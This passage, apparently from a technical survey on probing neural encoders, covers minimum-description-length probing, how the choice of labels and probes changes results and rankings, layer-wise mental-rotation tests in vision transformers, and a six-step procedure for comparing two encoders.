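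Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, two people both have the embeddings, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With 45 parts of speech, a label takes 5.5 bits without a probe and only 0.15 bits if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9.

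The sender transmits the first small block of labels without a probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block, use it for the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | hᵢ₊₁)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the next block's labels y given the embeddings h. The total is short if the probe learns the task from few examples.

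On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. This measure, called description length, also distinguished a trained ELMo from a version with random weights above the word embeddings. On a part-of-speech task, the trained model had an accuracy of 97.8% and a description length of 192 kilobits, while the version with random weights had an accuracy of 95.7% and a description length of 294 kilobits.

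If the labels contain only the class, description length can't reveal a response to brightening, and on average it would be the same for B and C. With brightness as the target, description length could show that B's simple code is easier to learn than C's.

What a probe reveals also depends on the choice of labels. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes linear probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Their accuracy was only 62% to 75% in distinguishing black stones from white ones, but 99% in distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's. Someone who tried only the first set of labels could wrongly conclude that a linear probe can't recover the board state.

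### Changing the probe changes the ranking

Zaiem and colleagues tested their nine speech encoders on seven tasks, with two different probes for each. The rank correlation between the two sets of results would be 1 if the probe made no difference to the ranking. It was 0.97 for transcribing LibriSpeech, but 0.75 for recognising speakers, 0.56 for conversational English, 0.34 for emotion and 0.15 for Basque. With only nine encoders, the exact correlations are uncertain, but the changes in individual rankings are large.

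For emotion, the first probe was a linear layer on the averaged frames, and the second was a larger network that could use the order of the frames. With the second probe, HuBERT Base rose from fourth place (67.5%) to first (78.2%), while wav2vec 2.0 Large fell from third (69.3%) to last (68.4%). The large version of each encoder did better than the base version with the linear probe, but the second probe reversed this order for three of the four encoder families.

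The stability on LibriSpeech, which the four-axis study also used, may not be typical, because the encoders' training data usually includes that corpus. The larger probes did better on unfamiliar data too, so their advantage wasn't just overfitting. For example, emotion accuracy on a different set of English recordings averaged, across three encoders, 49.4% with the larger probe and 46.4% with the linear one.

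The probe also affects which layers contribute to the result. Zaiem and colleagues let each probe learn a weighted average of all layers. For emotion, the linear probe relied on a single late layer, while the larger one generally used several. When they gave the larger probe the linear probe's layer weights, its average accuracy across four encoders fell from about 73% to 69%, so part of its advantage came from using different layers.

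### The final layer can give the wrong answer

Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, each in three sizes, in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*. A small network took the embeddings of two pictures and classified the second as showing either the same object from another angle or its mirror image. The task had seven versions with 20,000 pairs each, and the objects included block figures, strings of letters and tabletop scenes of fruit.

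Accuracy often levelled off in the middle layers and fell towards the end. On the hardest version, with freely rotated block figures, only the largest DINOv3 succeeded, and only around layers 18 and 19. Someone who tested only the final layers would have concluded that no encoder retained the necessary information. Using the CLS token instead of the average of the patches also reduced accuracy considerably.

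The masked autoencoder failed at every layer, although it came second of six when Rashtchian and colleagues used probes to identify 31 transformations. Mason and colleagues suggest that learning to reconstruct pixels doesn't capture the geometry of objects. But they tested the average of the patch embeddings, so the separate embeddings may still contain the missing information.

### A procedure for comparing two encoders

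These results suggest the following test for whether two equally accurate encoders respond differently to a transformation:

1. **Match accuracy.** Train the same linear and non-linear probes on both encoders, and compare pairs whose scores differ by no more than they vary between runs. Otherwise, a difference in response could simply reflect one encoder being better at the task. Using more than one probe matters because encoders that tie with a linear probe can be far apart with a larger one.

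2. **Fix the layer and pooling.** Choose them on separate validation data before looking at the responses to the transformation, or report every layer. Choosing the most striking layer afterwards makes a chance difference more likely. Comparing only final layers can also miss information that both encoders hold earlier.

3. **Include a randomly initialised encoder.** Give it the same architecture and run it through every measurement. Random networks can support accurate probes and produce very similar embeddings for unrelated inputs, so this shows how much of a score arises without training.

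4. **Add unrelated-pair and copy baselines.** Without them, a narrow cone of embeddings can pass for invariance, and a probe that merely copies the old embedding can pass for one that has found a rule.

5. **Vary the strength of the transformation.** Start with changes as small as those in ordinary data, increase them gradually, and report the whole curve. An average can hide a sudden failure like that of the class probe on toy encoder D.

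6. **Repeat over seeds.** Retrain the probes with different starting weights and data splits, and draw new random transformations. When Voita and Titov changed only the seed, ELMo's first and second layers swapped places in accuracy (97.48% against 97.31%, then 97.38% against 97.48%). If the aim is to compare training methods, also repeat the pretraining, because new probe seeds can't show how much two encoders trained in the same way would differ.
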